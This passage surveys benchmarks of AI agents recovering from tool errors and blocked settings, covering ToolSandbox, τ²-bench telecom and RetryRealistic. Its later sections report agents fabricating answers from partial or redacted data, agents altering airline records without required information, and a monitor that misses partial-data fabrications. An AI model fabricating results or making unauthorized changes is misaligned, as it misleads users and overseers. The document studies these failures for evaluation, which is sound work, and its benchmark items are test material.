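There appear to be no published State Dependency scores for models released in 2025 or 2026. Researchers still use ToolSandbox, but newer results either cover all its tasks together or combine them with another benchmark.

Hwang and colleagues ran nine open-weight models on 207 ToolSandbox tasks. Average scores ranged from 0.420 for Qwen3.5-2B, a very small model, to 0.726 for gpt-oss-120b. In 2024, the best open-weight model averaged 31.4 out of 100 on the full benchmark, and GPT-4o averaged 73.0. The task sets differ, so the comparison is rough, but open-weight models have clearly improved a lot. The averages don't show how much of that improvement came from handling blocked settings better.

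GPT-6 models have also attempted ToolSandbox tasks. *SO-Arena* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark mainly for models that choose quickly from a list of options without writing out their reasoning, and includes GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna for comparison. Its tool-use section has 282 interactive tasks from ToolSandbox and the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard. Sol scored 99 on the easy tasks, 88 on the medium and 66 on the hard, while Luna scored 96, 86 and 68.

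The hard tasks evidently still gave these models trouble, but the scores combine both benchmarks and don't report repairs separately. Li and colleagues also had the models choose each action from a menu, so they didn't have to compose the calls themselves. If the menu includes turning off low battery mode, that option could serve as a hint.

*MM-ToolSandBox* (Ma, Feng and colleagues, 2026), also from Apple, is the closest thing to a successor. It expands the simulated phone from 34 tools to 511 and adds images, so a user might send a photo of an event poster and ask the agent to put the event on a calendar. The 258 main scenarios test whether agents can extract information from images and act on it over several rounds of conversation.

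Some of what is needed to test repairs is still there. Tools still carry information about the settings they depend on, and the simulated user still has instructions to let the agent change those settings. But Ma and colleagues don't have a State Dependency category or report a score for it. Their categories of difficulty cover users who change the goal, users who give incorrect details, and tasks that involve updating or deleting existing records.

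The agent would also face a different test if a setting did block a tool. It can't see all 511 tools at once, so it might have to search for one that turns off low battery mode. But its prompt includes advice that the original left out, which is to inspect the error and retry when something fails, and to search for relevant tools before saying that it can't do something.

Ma and colleagues also replaced milestones with two measures. The first, Entity F1, compares the changes the agent made to the databases with the changes it should have made. For the second, a language model judges each run and passes it only if it meets five criteria, including completing the task, getting the details right and avoiding unintended actions.

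These measures can give very different results for the same run, as the unsent message shows. Suppose a scenario expects three changes: low battery mode off, cellular service on and a new message. An agent that makes only the first two has a precision of 1, because it made no wrong changes, and a recall of two-thirds, because it missed one. Its Entity F1 is 0.8, which is higher than its milestone score, but the judge should fail it for not completing the task.

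Entity F1 and the judge's verdicts similarly diverge on actual runs, though usually for other reasons. Among runs with an Entity F1 of at least 0.8, the judge failed 52% of GPT-5.4's and 48% of Claude 4.5 Opus's. In most of these failures, the agent performed the main action but got a detail wrong, missed an instruction or did something extra. The two measures also rank the models differently. GPT-5.4 had the higher Entity F1 (0.865 vs. 0.848), but Opus passed more of its runs (48.8% vs. 41.5%). The judge is imperfect, since it agreed with a majority of three human experts on 86 of 100 runs and was stricter than they were.

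Even the stricter measure is weak evidence about repairs in this benchmark, because about half the failures of the stronger models came from misreading an image. Entity F1 is still relevant to repairs in one way, since it falls to zero if the agent changes a database table that the scenario doesn't list. If the settings table isn't listed, an agent that switches settings unnecessarily could lose all its credit.

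## τ²-bench telecom: repairing a phone that only the customer can touch

On ToolSandbox's simulated phone, an agent that works out why a tool failed can fix the cause with its own tools. A phone company's support agent rarely can, because the customer has the phone. The agent has to find the fault by asking questions and fix it by giving instructions. The telecom tasks in *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) give a language model this job. The benchmark comes from Sierra, a company that builds customer-service agents, and also has retail and airline tasks in which only the agent can change anything.

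### Two sets of tools

In the telecom tasks, the agent has 13 tools for working with the carrier's records. It can look up a customer, read the details of a phone line, send a request for payment, lift a suspension or add data to a plan.

GPT-4.1 plays the customer, who has 30 tools. Half read something, such as the status bar or the connection speed. The other half change something, such as airplane mode, the SIM card's position in its slot or an app's permissions. The customer may use a phone tool only when the agent asks, must use one at a time and must not make up the result. The agent can't see these calls or their output, so it knows about the phone only from what the customer describes.

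This setup divides the four steps of recovery between two parties. The customer notices the failure and contacts the carrier. The agent diagnoses the problem by choosing what the customer should check, and the customer carries out most of the repairs. The customer only wanted a working phone, so there is little left to resume. These tasks therefore don't test whether an agent remembers an unsent message after fixing a setting.

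Some repairs require the agent and the customer to take turns. If the carrier has suspended a line over an unpaid bill, the agent sends a payment request, the customer pays it, the agent lifts the suspension, and the customer restarts the phone. Each step depends on the one before it, and neither the agent nor the customer has the tools to do them all.

The agent can't change a phone setting without the customer knowing, but it can still spend the customer's money. The carrier's rules require the agent to confirm the price before adding data, and one sample customer will accept 2 GB of extra data but not a new plan. However, Barres and colleagues score the telecom tasks only by checking the final state, so an agent that added data without confirming the price could still pass.

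### Building tasks from small faults

Barres and colleagues wrote a set of small faults and had a program combine them into tasks. Each fault comes with three kinds of function. For airplane mode, they are:

- `set_airplane_mode(True)`, which creates the fault before the conversation starts
- `toggle_airplane_mode()`, which solves it and is one of the customer's tools
- `assert_service_status("connected")`, which tests at the end whether the phone has service

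Faults that exclude one another, or that are alternatives, share a group. To make a task, the program takes at most one fault from each group and combines their functions. For example, three groups containing one, one and two faults would give 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 combinations, or 11 without the one that leaves the phone working. The 2,285 telecom tasks draw on 15 groups and three kinds of complaint: no service, missing or slow mobile data, and picture messages that won't send.

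The program also checks each task by creating the faults, running the solutions and confirming that every test passes. It then confirms that the task remains unsolved until the last solution has run, which rules out tasks with an unnecessary repair. ToolSandbox relied on human annotators for much of this work.

The benchmark uses 114 of the 2,285 tasks, chosen to balance the kinds of complaint and the number of faults. Of these, 29 are about service, 36 about mobile data and 49 about picture messages. Picture messages need mobile data, which in turn needs cellular service. A service task takes 2.3 actions to solve on average, a data task 4.3 and a picture-message task 6.0, with a maximum of 12.

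Every task in the sample combines at least two of these building blocks, and six tasks combine nine. Scoring is all or nothing, so an agent that gets the customer to fix eight of nine faults scores the same as one that gets none fixed. Under ToolSandbox's milestone scoring, the first agent would get most of the credit.

### A phone with two faults

In one of the tasks that Barres and colleagues print in full, a customer named John Smith reports that his phone has shown "No Service" for hours. Airplane mode is on, and the SIM card has come loose. Either fault is enough to cut off service:

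| Airplane mode | SIM card | Service |
|---|---|---|
| On | Loose | None |
| Off | Loose | None |
| On | Seated | None |
| Off | Seated | Connected |

The agent looks up the customer's account, then asks whether airplane mode is on and whether he sees any signal bars. The customer checks the network status and replies that airplane mode is on and there are no bars. At the agent's request, he turns airplane mode off, but the status bar still shows no signal. The agent asks him to check the SIM card, which the phone doesn't recognize. He takes it out and puts it back in, and the phone connects to 5G with a full signal.

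The symptom remains after the first repair, so the agent has to keep that change and look for another cause. If it took the remaining symptom as proof of a wrong diagnosis, it might have the customer turn airplane mode back on, and then no later repair would work. The two repairs can be made in either order, unlike with low battery mode on ToolSandbox. But ToolSandbox returns a `PermissionError` that identifies what is in the way, while this phone shows no message about the second fault.

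When the customer checked the network status early on, the output also listed the SIM card as invalid. He reported only what the agent had asked about, so the agent had to ask another question to learn about the SIM card. In a second run of the same task, the agent operated the phone itself and saw the entire output. That run took eight tool calls and no conversation, while the run with the customer took five tool calls, four of them his, and 14 messages.

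### The scores of 2025

Barres and colleagues ran each task four times and reported results as pass^k, a measure of how likely an agent is to solve a task in all of *k* independent attempts. If an agent solves a task in *c* of *n* runs, the estimate for that task is

$$\text{pass}^k = \binom{c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

For each task, pass^*k* is the share of all possible groups of *k* runs in which every run succeeded. An agent that succeeds in three of four runs gets 0.75 for *k* = 1, 0.5 for *k* = 2 and 0 for *k* = 4. The benchmark score is the average over all tasks, so pass^1 is the ordinary success rate.

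Higher values of *k* measure consistency. Suppose one agent always solves the same half of the tasks, while another has a 50% chance of solving each task. Both have a pass^1 of 50%, but the first has a pass^4 of 50% and the second about 6%. A carrier could give the first agent only the problems it handles well, but couldn't do this with the second because it is equally unreliable on every task.

GPT-4.1 had a pass^1 of 34% on the telecom tasks, o4-mini 42% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 49%. GPT-4.1 did much better on the retail (74%) and airline (56%) tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's pass^1 was about the same on telecom and airline tasks, but its telecom score fell faster as *k* increased.

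GPT-4.1 and o4-mini succeeded less often as tasks required more actions, and almost never when a task required more than seven. All-or-nothing scoring partly explains this, since every extra fault is another chance to fail. All the models had more trouble with mobile data and picture messages than with a simple loss of service.

The customer's personality also affected how well agents did. Some tasks describe the customer as a 41-year-old office administrator who is comfortable with everyday phone functions, and others as a 64-year-old retired librarian who gets flustered and worries that restarting the phone will delete her photos. Agents tended to do better with the administrator. When the customer had no description, they did about as badly as with the librarian, or worse.

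### What guiding a customer costs

An agent can fail these tasks because it can't work out the repair or because it can't get the customer to carry it out. To separate the two causes, Barres and colleagues ran GPT-4.1 and o4-mini under two further conditions. In one, there was no customer, and the agent received a written summary of the problem and operated the phone itself. In the other, the agent had to guide a customer as usual but received the full list of tool calls that would solve the task.

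Adding the customer lowered GPT-4.1's success rate by 18 points and o4-mini's by 25. Adding those drops back to their ordinary scores implies that GPT-4.1 solved about 52% of the tasks alone and o4-mini about 67%. Giving the agents the solution also helped o4-mini more than GPT-4.1, though both improved.

Barres and colleagues conclude that coordination and communication are the critical bottlenecks, more than reasoning, but their results support a weaker claim. GPT-4.1 failed about 48% of the tasks when it worked alone, and having to guide a customer lowered its success rate by a further 18 points. For o4-mini the two figures are closer, at about 33% and 25 points. On the tasks that required the most actions, the gap between working alone and guiding a customer shrank from 30 or 40 points to less than 20, because agents working alone failed most of those tasks too.

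The 18- and 25-point gaps measure the overall effect of working through a customer, and the difficulty of giving clear instructions is only part of that. An agent working alone reads the phone's output directly, as in the case of the invalid SIM card. It learns what counts as success from the written summary instead of from the customer, and it can't fail a task because of a customer's mistake.

### A repair manual in the prompt

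An agent in these tasks doesn't have to know much about phones, because its prompt contains a long troubleshooting policy. The policy describes 28 things the customer can do on the phone, lists the common causes of each complaint, and pairs each check with a repair. If the network status shows that mobile data is off, for example, the agent should have the customer turn it on. If the phone has the wrong settings for reaching the carrier's data network, the customer should reset them and then restart the phone, because the reset takes effect only after a restart.

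The manual also tells the agent when to stop trying to fix a problem. If the SIM card is locked, the agent must hand the customer over to a human. If a line's contract has ended, the agent may not lift the suspension, even after the customer has paid every bill. The agent can recognize these standing blocks by reading the rules, whereas ToolSandbox gives its agents no such rules.

The agent mostly follows a procedure rather than diagnosing the problem unaided, but it still needs some judgment. The manual tells it to have the customer reseat the SIM card if the card's status is "Missing". In John Smith's case, the phone instead reported an invalid or unrecognized card, and the agent had to realize that the same repair was worth trying. The agent also has to decide which checks to make first and keep track of what the customer has already tried.

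A second version of the manual gives more specific steps for working through each kind of complaint. It improved the scores of GPT-4.1 and o4-mini only slightly, whether or not they worked with a customer. The extra detail should have helped a lot if the agents had been failing mainly because they didn't know how to find the fault. The small gain suggests that the original manual already contained most of the necessary knowledge, and that the agents struggled to apply it over a long series of steps.

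The evidence is indirect because Barres and colleagues compare one manual with another, rather than with no manual. An agent without a manual might do nearly as well, because advice about airplane mode and SIM cards is common on the internet. The more detailed manual also lowered the scores of agents that had already received the solution. Barres and colleagues suspect that the extra instructions confused these agents.

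### Near-perfect scores in 2026

The 2025 scores went out of date quickly. GPT-5 scores 95.8% on the benchmark's public leaderboard. It scores 93.9%, with a standard error of 2.3 points, on the version in Inspect Evals, a collection of tests from the UK government. However, the abstract of *τ²-Bench* for a 2026 conference still gives 34–49% as the range for "even the best current assistants".

By February 2026, the leading models had almost nothing left to gain. Anthropic published these scores in its system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a report on the model's abilities and risks:

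| Model | Telecom | Retail |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.3% | 91.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.7% | 82.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.2% | 88.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98.0% | 86.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.0% | 85.3% |

The telecom scores span 1.3 points. Each of the 114 tasks is worth 0.9 points, so the best and worst of these models are about one and a half tasks apart, too close to rank. The retail scores are more spread out, spanning almost ten points. Stanford AIMS's *tau2-bench*, an entry in a database of benchmark results, lists the whole benchmark as saturated, meaning that the best models score too high for it to distinguish them.

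Differences in how researchers run the test can also affect scores more than differences between models. *Trajectory2Gym* (Hu, Wen and colleagues, 2026) cites telecom scores of 89.7% for GPT-5.2 and 92.3% for Claude Opus 4.5. Both scores are lower than in Anthropic's table, GPT-5.2's by nine points, and Anthropic's table has GPT-5.2 ahead. A buyer therefore can't use a half-point lead on this test to judge which model would make the better support agent.

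A model that scores 99% on the telecom tasks can still fail to diagnose many other faults. Anthropic's system card also reports results on OpenRCA, in which a model has to find the root cause of a software failure in a company's logs and other monitoring data. Claude Opus 4.6 fully identified the cause in 34.9% of cases, Opus 4.5 in 26.9% and Sonnet 4.5 in 12.9%. These three models are almost tied on the telecom tasks, so models with similar telecom scores can differ greatly in their ability to find a cause. OpenRCA is harder in several ways, including the amount of data, so its lack of a manual can't explain the whole difference.

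In March 2026, Barres and his colleagues at Sierra released τ³-bench, which adds banking tasks to *τ²-Bench*. In these tasks, the agent has to find the procedure first, by searching 698 company documents instead of reading a manual in the prompt. GPT-5.2, which scores near the maximum on the telecom tasks, solved about 25% of the banking tasks. When it was given exactly the documents it needed, it still solved only 40%, so finding the right documents was just part of the problem. The banking tasks involve disputed payments and frozen cards rather than broken settings, so they don't replace the telecom tasks as a test of repair.

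### Small models that reach for the customer's phone

The telecom tasks still separate small models from one another. Hu and colleagues tested five sizes of Qwen3, an open-weight model family, before and after training them on conversations built to include errors, recoveries and steps that depend on earlier ones:

| Qwen3 model (parameters) | Telecom score before | Telecom score after |
|---|---|---|
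| 1.7 billion | 40.0% | 50.0% |
| 4 billion | 22.5% | 85.0% |
| 8 billion | 20.0% | 95.0% |
| 14 billion | 15.0% | 82.5% |
| 30 billion | 12.5% | 95.0% |

All the scores are multiples of 2.5, so Hu and colleagues probably used 40 tasks, and they ran each task only once. Gaps of a few points therefore mean little, but gains of 60 points or more are too large to be noise. Before training, the smallest model did best and the largest did worst, so size alone didn't help. After training, the 8-billion-parameter model scored about the same as GPT-5. This fits the view that the test mostly rewards following a procedure, which a small model can learn from examples. But Hu and colleagues built the training conversations in the benchmarks' own simulated environments, so the gains may not hold for a carrier with a different manual.

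One of the transcripts they print shows how a model can fail before it reaches the diagnosis. A customer in France wants excellent mobile data speed, but the phone has roaming off and a data-saving mode on. The agent runs on MUA-RL-8B, a model from another research group that scored 7.5% on the telecom tasks. After learning that roaming is off, the agent calls `check_network_status`, one of the customer's tools, and gets an error saying that no such tool exists. It then tries `check_status_bar`, `check_apn_settings` and `check_data_restriction_status`, with the same result. After ten such calls, the benchmark ends the run because of too many errors.

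The tool names are correct, and most of the calls would make sense for someone holding the phone. The agent got the names from the manual, which lists them as things the customer can do, but it missed that it must ask the customer to do them. Each time it got an error that a tool was unavailable, it tried another tool from the same list. An agent working alone with all the phone's tools could have made these calls without trouble, so this failure comes entirely from the division of control between agent and customer.

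Hu and colleagues' own 8-billion-parameter model solved the same task. It had the customer turn on roaming and run a speed test, which showed 55 Mbps, rated "Good", but the customer wanted "Excellent". The agent then asked about data restrictions and had the customer turn off the data-saving mode, and the next test showed 275 Mbps. Unlike John Smith's agent, this one could see that its first repair had helped.

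The trained model still made a subtler version of the same mistake. In another task, the customer had an unpaid bill, airplane mode was on, and the phone had the wrong data settings. The agent sent a payment request for $65, and the customer agreed to pay and asked what to do next. The agent then transferred him to a human instead of telling him to go ahead. It explained that it had no tool for making the payment, which was true, but the customer had one. A weaker model, which scored only 15% on the telecom tasks, had the customer pay, restored the line, and guided him through both repairs on the phone. That conversation took 64 messages, while the trained model transferred the customer after 24.

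In both failures, the agent lacked a tool and acted as if nobody else had it either. One agent kept calling the tool, and the other gave up. Each failure comes from a single conversation chosen as an illustration, so the two don't show how often agents make this mistake. But they do show a kind of block that doesn't exist on ToolSandbox, one that the agent can remove only by asking someone else to act.

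### How far to trust the tasks and the customer

No published audit appears to report an error rate for the telecom tasks. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues (2026) had experts review 496 runs on four families of tool-use benchmarks and found that the official verdict was wrong in 18.5% of them. For τ²-bench, they reviewed only the retail tasks. The telecom tasks should be less prone to some of these errors, such as incorrect answers in the scoring key, because a program has confirmed that each listed solution works.

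That check can confirm that a repair restores service, but not that the customer's instructions are clear or that the manual permits the repair. Sierra corrected tasks in the retail, airline and telecom sets for τ³-bench, many in response to an audit by Amazon and some at Anthropic's suggestion. Its announcement doesn't break the corrections down by set. Scores from before and after March 2026 may therefore not be strictly comparable, although with top scores near 99%, few telecom tasks can have been impossible to pass.

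The simulated customer is another source of error. Barres and colleagues had annotators read 50 telecom conversations, and the customer made a mistake in eight (16%). In all eight, the customer ended the conversation as though the agent had already transferred them to a human. Three of these mistakes made the task impossible. The retail and airline customers, who have no tools, made mistakes in 40% and 47% of conversations. Barres and colleagues attribute the difference to the phone, since a customer who has to read a status bar has fewer chances to make up an answer.

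The simulated phone also makes the customer unrealistically capable. When the agent asks the customer to reseat the SIM card, the customer calls a function and the card goes in properly. These tools always work, even for the flustered librarian. A real customer might not find the tray, or might turn off Wi-Fi when asked to turn off airplane mode. Barres and colleagues acknowledge that the benchmark doesn't explicitly model the knowledge gap between experts and novices, which is much of what makes phone support difficult.

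*CUEing User Simulators* (2026) compares human and simulated users on τ²-bench. Agents succeeded in 61% of conversations with humans and 70% of those in which the model GPT-5.4 Mini played the user without any special preparation. Excluding failures caused by the user or the test environment, the rates were 75% and 81%. These results are only a loose guide to the telecom tasks, where the phone constrains what the customer can say, but they suggest that an agent with a nearly perfect score against a simulated customer would do somewhat worse with a real one.

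## RetryRealistic: real file permissions, and faults that give no error

ToolSandbox and τ²-bench both simulate a phone, so every error in them is a message that the benchmark's programmers wrote. Kaynar and colleagues, at Carnegie Mellon University, built a testbed called RetryRealistic that replaces much of the simulation with real software. The agent works with files on an actual disk, SQLite databases and a small web server on the same machine. In one of the faults, the operating system won't let the agent open a file until someone changes the file's permissions. The most useful result for the study of repair comes from comparing agents that could change the permissions with agents that couldn't.

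### A file that is really unreadable

The agent has eight tools. Four read, write, list and check for files, and the others run shell commands, query databases, send web requests and do arithmetic. Each of the 30 tasks has a known answer, such as the total revenue in a table of sales. The minimum number of tool calls ranges from two to seven, depending on the task.

Each faulty run contains one fault, which affects a tool call chosen in advance. Three of the nine faults are transient, so repeating the call has a 50% chance of working. The other six last for the whole run. Kaynar and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.1-70B, DeepSeek-V4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, and ran each task three times with every fault that suited it. That made 2,100 faulty runs, or 525 per model. In 118 of the 2,100 runs, the agent never made the chosen call, so the fault never took effect, but the results still include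 these runs.

Most of the faults are simulated. A program between the agent and its tools intercepts the chosen call and returns an error, such as SQLite's "database is locked" message, although nothing has locked the database. The unreadable file is a real fault, because the testbed removes all of the file's permissions before the run starts and the operating system then rejects any attempt to open it. The agent should get the same error whether it uses the file-reading tool, `cat` (a shell command that prints a file) or a Python script.

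An imitation error leaves the data intact, so an agent can often get around it by using another tool, but there is nothing to repair. With the unreadable file, the agent can list the permissions, see that there are none, and restore them with `chmod`, the standard command for changing permissions. The file then opens normally.

Claude Opus 5.5 grades each run by comparing the agent's final answer with the known answer. A run is correct if the answer is right, however the agent reached it. Every other run is graded as either a fabrication or an honest failure. Two other models that graded a sample of 216 runs this way agreed on 94% of them. When they labeled the agent's behavior instead (for example, as a retry loop), they agreed on only 67%.

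These categories are broad. A slip in arithmetic counts as a fabrication, and an agent that uses up its 20 steps without answering counts as an honest failure. Across the four models, the results were:

| Fault | If the agent repeats the call | Correct | Fabricated | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial data, no error | Partial again | 39.5% | 38.3% | 22.2% |
| Garbled data, no error | Garbled again | 55.6% | 16.4% | 28.1% |
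| Permission denied | Fails again | 6.6% | 15.3% | 78.1% |
| Timeout | Works half the time | 60.0% | 14.7% | 25.3% |
| Network error | Works half the time | 58.3% | 13.9% | 27.8% |
| Login required | Fails again | 33.3% | 13.2% | 53.4% |
| Command exits with an error | Fails again | 55.6% | 11.1% | 33.3% |
| Not found | Fails again | 58.6% | 11.1% | 30.3% |
| Database locked | Works half the time | 55.3% | 6.1% | 38.6% |

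Agents answered 58.6% of tasks correctly when they got a "not found" error, compared with 6.6% when they lacked permission. Both errors last equally long, and every task is supposed to offer another route to the answer. The gap probably arises because the "not found" error is simulated and affects only certain calls, while missing permissions affect every tool that might open the file.

### What changes when the agent can use chmod

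The permission results in the table come from runs in which the agent couldn't change permissions. They are consistent with a total of 288 runs (24 tasks, four models and three attempts each), which would mean 19 correct answers, 44 fabrications and 225 honest failures. Because the agents couldn't remove the block, reporting it was usually the best response available.

Kaynar and colleagues then let agents change permissions on the same 24 tasks. DeepSeek-V4 went from 9.7% correct (about 7 of 72 runs) to 81.9% (about 59 runs). Llama-3.1-8B went from 0% to 4.2% (about 3 runs).

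DeepSeek's overall average implies that it answered about 77% of tasks correctly under the other eight faults, so once it could change permissions, an unreadable file was no more of an obstacle to it than an ordinary fault. By the same calculation, Llama answered only about 22% correctly under the other faults, so even a perfect repair would probably not have brought it near DeepSeek's 81.9%. The gap between Llama's 4% and that 22% is a fairer measure of how badly it did at repairs.

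The comparison shows that noticing a block and repairing it are different abilities. When neither model could use `chmod`, their scores were less than ten points apart, because even an agent that understood the problem had little it could do. All four models together produced only 44 fabrications, so at least 28 of Llama's 72 runs must have failed without fabricating an answer. Yet Llama almost never reached a correct answer when the repair became possible. The scores don't show where it got stuck. It may not have thought of `chmod`, or it may have opened the file and then made a mistake in the rest of the task.

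Kaynar and colleagues write that their ordinary test blocks this kind of repair and that they lifted the block for the comparison. They don't say whether the agent's instructions then mentioned that it could change permissions, so it's unclear how much initiative DeepSeek showed. If the instructions did mention it, the test measures whether an agent can carry out a suggested repair. Otherwise, DeepSeek had to come up with the repair itself and find out by trying that it worked. It would also have changed permissions without being told it could, and whether an agent should do that is a separate question.

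*AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026), a tool for testing agents, scores the same kind of situation the opposite way. In ten of its scenarios a tool denies permission, and an agent passes only if it reports the failure and doesn't try a workaround. An agent that immediately tried `chmod` would therefore do well on RetryRealistic and badly on these scenarios.

The evidence on repair is also narrow. Kaynar and colleagues write that only DeepSeek used the new freedom to recover substantially, but they give figures for just two of the four models. The comparison covers 24 tasks and one repair, which takes a single well-known command. Agents can read in the error message that permission is the problem, and no second setting blocks the repair, whereas low battery mode does in ToolSandbox. Only the final answer is scored, so an agent could also pass after making the file readable to everyone on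 the machine.

### Partial data that looks complete

A permission error shows the agent that something is wrong, but a tool can also return partial data without an error. When that happened, 38.3% of runs ended in a fabrication, such as a sales total based on half of the table's rows. A model with a good success rate can still fabricate often. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered 62.9% of all faulty runs correctly, not far behind DeepSeek's 67.6%, but it fabricated in 19.0% of them, compared with 5.5% for DeepSeek. Even DeepSeek fabricated in 27.2% of its runs with partial data.

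The 38.3% figure probably understates the problem, because the fault changed the data in only 223 of the 324 runs. In the rest, the agent never made the chosen call, or the call returned something the fault couldn't alter, such as a single row. If all the fabrications came from those 223 runs, the rate among them would be 56%. But some of these errors would be very hard to catch. In responses from the web server, the fault rescales the numbers instead of removing rows, and an agent has no reason to doubt a plausible number unless it has another source to compare it with.

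Garbled data also arrived without an error, but it led to fabrication in only 16.4% of runs, about as often as a timeout did. So the fabrications depend on the data looking usable as well as on the missing error message.

To test this, Kaynar and colleagues kept the task, the affected call and the duration of the fault the same, and varied only what the tool returned. They used 27 tasks, with all four models and three runs each:

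| What the tool returned | Correct | Fabricated | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading partial data | 42.0% | 35.2% | 22.8% |
| A valid but empty result | 55.6% | 19.8% | 24.7% |
| A message that the data was unavailable | 60.5% | 16.0% | 23.5% |

Compared with partial data, the denial cut fabrications by 19 points and raised correct answers by about the same amount, while the share of honest failures barely changed. Agents that learned the data was unavailable generally found it another way rather than giving up more often. DeepSeek's fabrication rate fell from 25% to zero. Llama-3.1-8B's fell only from 37% to 33%, so this one small model produced about half of the fabrications that followed a denial.

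Kaynar and colleagues call the underlying mistake silent ingestion, meaning that the agent accepts faulty data when it first receives it and bases its answer on it. When partial or garbled data came back, the agent repeated the call at most once in 554 of 609 runs. This doesn't fit the other explanation they considered, that agents make things up after a long series of failed retries. Repeating the call wouldn't have exposed the fault, since the data would have come back faulty again. The agent would have had to check the result against something else, for instance by counting the rows with a different tool.

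They also conclude that how an agent fails depends more on the type of fault than on the model. But by their own calculation, the type of fault accounts for about 6% of the variation in fabrication and the model for about 4%. Most of the variation must come from elsewhere, such as the task or chance. They ran every task without a fault but don't report those scores, so it isn't clear how many of the wrong answers the agents would have given anyway.

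*Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026) supports the main finding with experiments in which Gemini 2.5 Flash had to call a tool that never returned a usable value. With a prompt typical of deployed agents, the model gave no dishonest answers when the tool's response had the status "error". When the status was "ok" but the value read "[REDACTED]" for lack of permission, 45.3% of answers were dishonest. How a tool presents a permission problem can therefore affect whether the model reports it honestly or fabricates an answer.

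The 45.3% needs careful interpretation because Sethi and colleagues count an answer as dishonest if it repeats the unusable content as though it were the value. A user who reads that the account balance is "[REDACTED]" at least knows the number is missing. Cutting data off also isn't always dangerous. When the cut removed the one value the user had asked for, only 3.5% of answers were dishonest. A sales table with half its rows cut off is more misleading because the remaining rows still add up to a total.

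Wrong data doesn't always lead to a wrong answer, either. In *When Tool Outputs Go Wrong*, researchers took runs in which an agent had answered a question correctly, altered one important tool result, and let the agent continue with working tools. The agents still reached the right answer in 87.5% of the runs judged, mostly without mentioning the contradiction. Their later calls returned accurate results, whereas partial data in RetryRealistic stays partial.

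An unsupported value can do more harm when the agent uses it to change something. *Tracing What Agents Change When Required Information Is Missing* describes tests on τ²-bench airline tasks in which a necessary lookup fails. Some agents still changed the airline's records without the required information. An agent can complete the task this way, so a high success rate could hide the problem.

### Whether reasoning and instructions help agents notice

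Agents in RetryRealistic normally write out their reasoning before each action. When Kaynar and colleagues removed this step, correct answers stayed at about 45.5%, but fabrications rose from 17.3% to 25.6%. The fabrication rate rose for every model and every fault, including from 38% to 52% with partial data. Honest failures must therefore have fallen from 37.1% to about 29%. Writing out their reasoning seems to have helped agents recognize when they didn't have an answer, but not to have helped them find more correct answers.

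Models trained to reason at length are not necessarily better at noticing faults. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) compared three such models with ordinary models from the same families on tasks from a function-calling benchmark. Each faulty run contained one fault. Agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of runs when the tool returned an error and in 58.8% when it returned a plausible wrong value. They also did so in 26.8% of runs when the call had succeeded, so the 58.8% includes some false alarms.

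The reasoning models noticed faults 9.3 points less often than the ordinary models but changed their next action 10.4 points more often, and the two groups recovered about equally well. These results are compatible with those from RetryRealistic, which compared the same model with and without written reasoning. Kraishan also judged noticing by what the agent wrote, so an agent that spotted a fault but didn't mention it counted as missing it. Neither experiment can explain why DeepSeek was so much better than Llama at repairing permissions. DeepSeek was the only reasoning model in RetryRealistic, but it differs from Llama in many other ways, and there is no report of the `chmod` comparison with DeepSeek's reasoning removed.

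General instructions to be careful have done little about silent faults. When Kaynar and colleagues told agents never to fabricate a value, the overall fabrication rate fell from 17.3% to 13.7%, but with partial data it rose from 38% to 40%. An agent that believes it has all the data sees no conflict with the instruction. When Kraishan asked agents to check whether each result was what they expected, the share of wrong values they noticed stayed at about 60%.

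Sethi and colleagues got much better results with a more specific instruction. When they required the model to declare whether retrieval was "OK" or "FAILED" before it answered, dishonest answers fell from 14.1% to 0.9%. In their tests, however, the model could see from the response that it had no usable value. The same instruction might help much less when an agent receives half a sales table, because the agent could sincerely declare that retrieval was OK.

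Checking the agent's work from outside has a similar weakness. Kaynar and colleagues added a monitor that combines a stronger language model with ordinary code. The code checks whether the values in the agent's answer appear in any tool's output and recalculates simple totals. The monitor raised correct answers from 45.6% to 56.3% and cut fabrications from 17.3% to 10.8%. With partial data, fabrications fell only from 38.3% to 32.1%. If the agent receives half a table, its total can be correct for those rows, so recalculating it doesn't show that the rest are missing. The language model also began supervising only after an error appeared, and it never stepped in during 224 of the 324 runs with partial data.

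The four models in RetryRealistic are well behind the best ones now available, so the exact rates are probably out of date. But newer models still make silent errors. *ArrivalBench* (2026) tests programs that agents write to process incoming data, which may arrive late, twice or out of order. When the models were not warned about this, Claude Opus 5 was silently wrong in 16.7% of cases and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7.0%. Writing such a program is a different job from reading a file, but both require the agent to question data that looks normal.

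### Settings that a phone screen doesn't show

An agent that operates a phone by looking at the screen and tapping it can face a similar problem. If the owner has denied a recording app access to the microphone, the app can look the same as it would with access until the agent taps Record and gets a permission prompt instead of a recording.

*The GUI Is Not the State* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) studies hidden facts like this one in real Android apps, but it doesn't test whether an agent can find and fix a setting. Most of its experiments concern a world model, which predicts what the screen will look like after a given action. Unlike an agent, a world model can't tap something to find out what happens, so it has to predict from the information it already has.

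The benchmark has 800 pairs of situations. The two situations in a pair have different histories but end on the same screen, and the same next action leads to different results. In one pair, an agent has either moved a file or cancelled the move. The search screen looks identical in both cases, but the search finds the file only if the move went through. A world model that gets only the current screen and the next action receives the same input both times, so it can't predict both results correctly. All three world models scored zero for this reason.

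Liu and colleagues then trained a small separate model to work out the hidden state from earlier screens and actions. With its help, the world models predicted both results correctly in 60% to 77% of pairs. Keeping notes on what had happened was much less reliable. In one check, an existing phone agent's notes recorded which of two file operations had succeeded, but a model reading those notes still got the state of the file wrong in 42 of 51 cases.

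The 800 pairs involve files, the clipboard, the order of playlists and timers, not settings that block a tool. A smaller test of ten other cases included microphone permission and location service, and the small model identified the state correctly in both versions of nine of the ten. But in each case, a GPT-based agent first wrote a question specifying which state to look for. The test therefore leaves out much of the diagnosis, since an agent facing a blocked tool has to work out for itself which setting matters.

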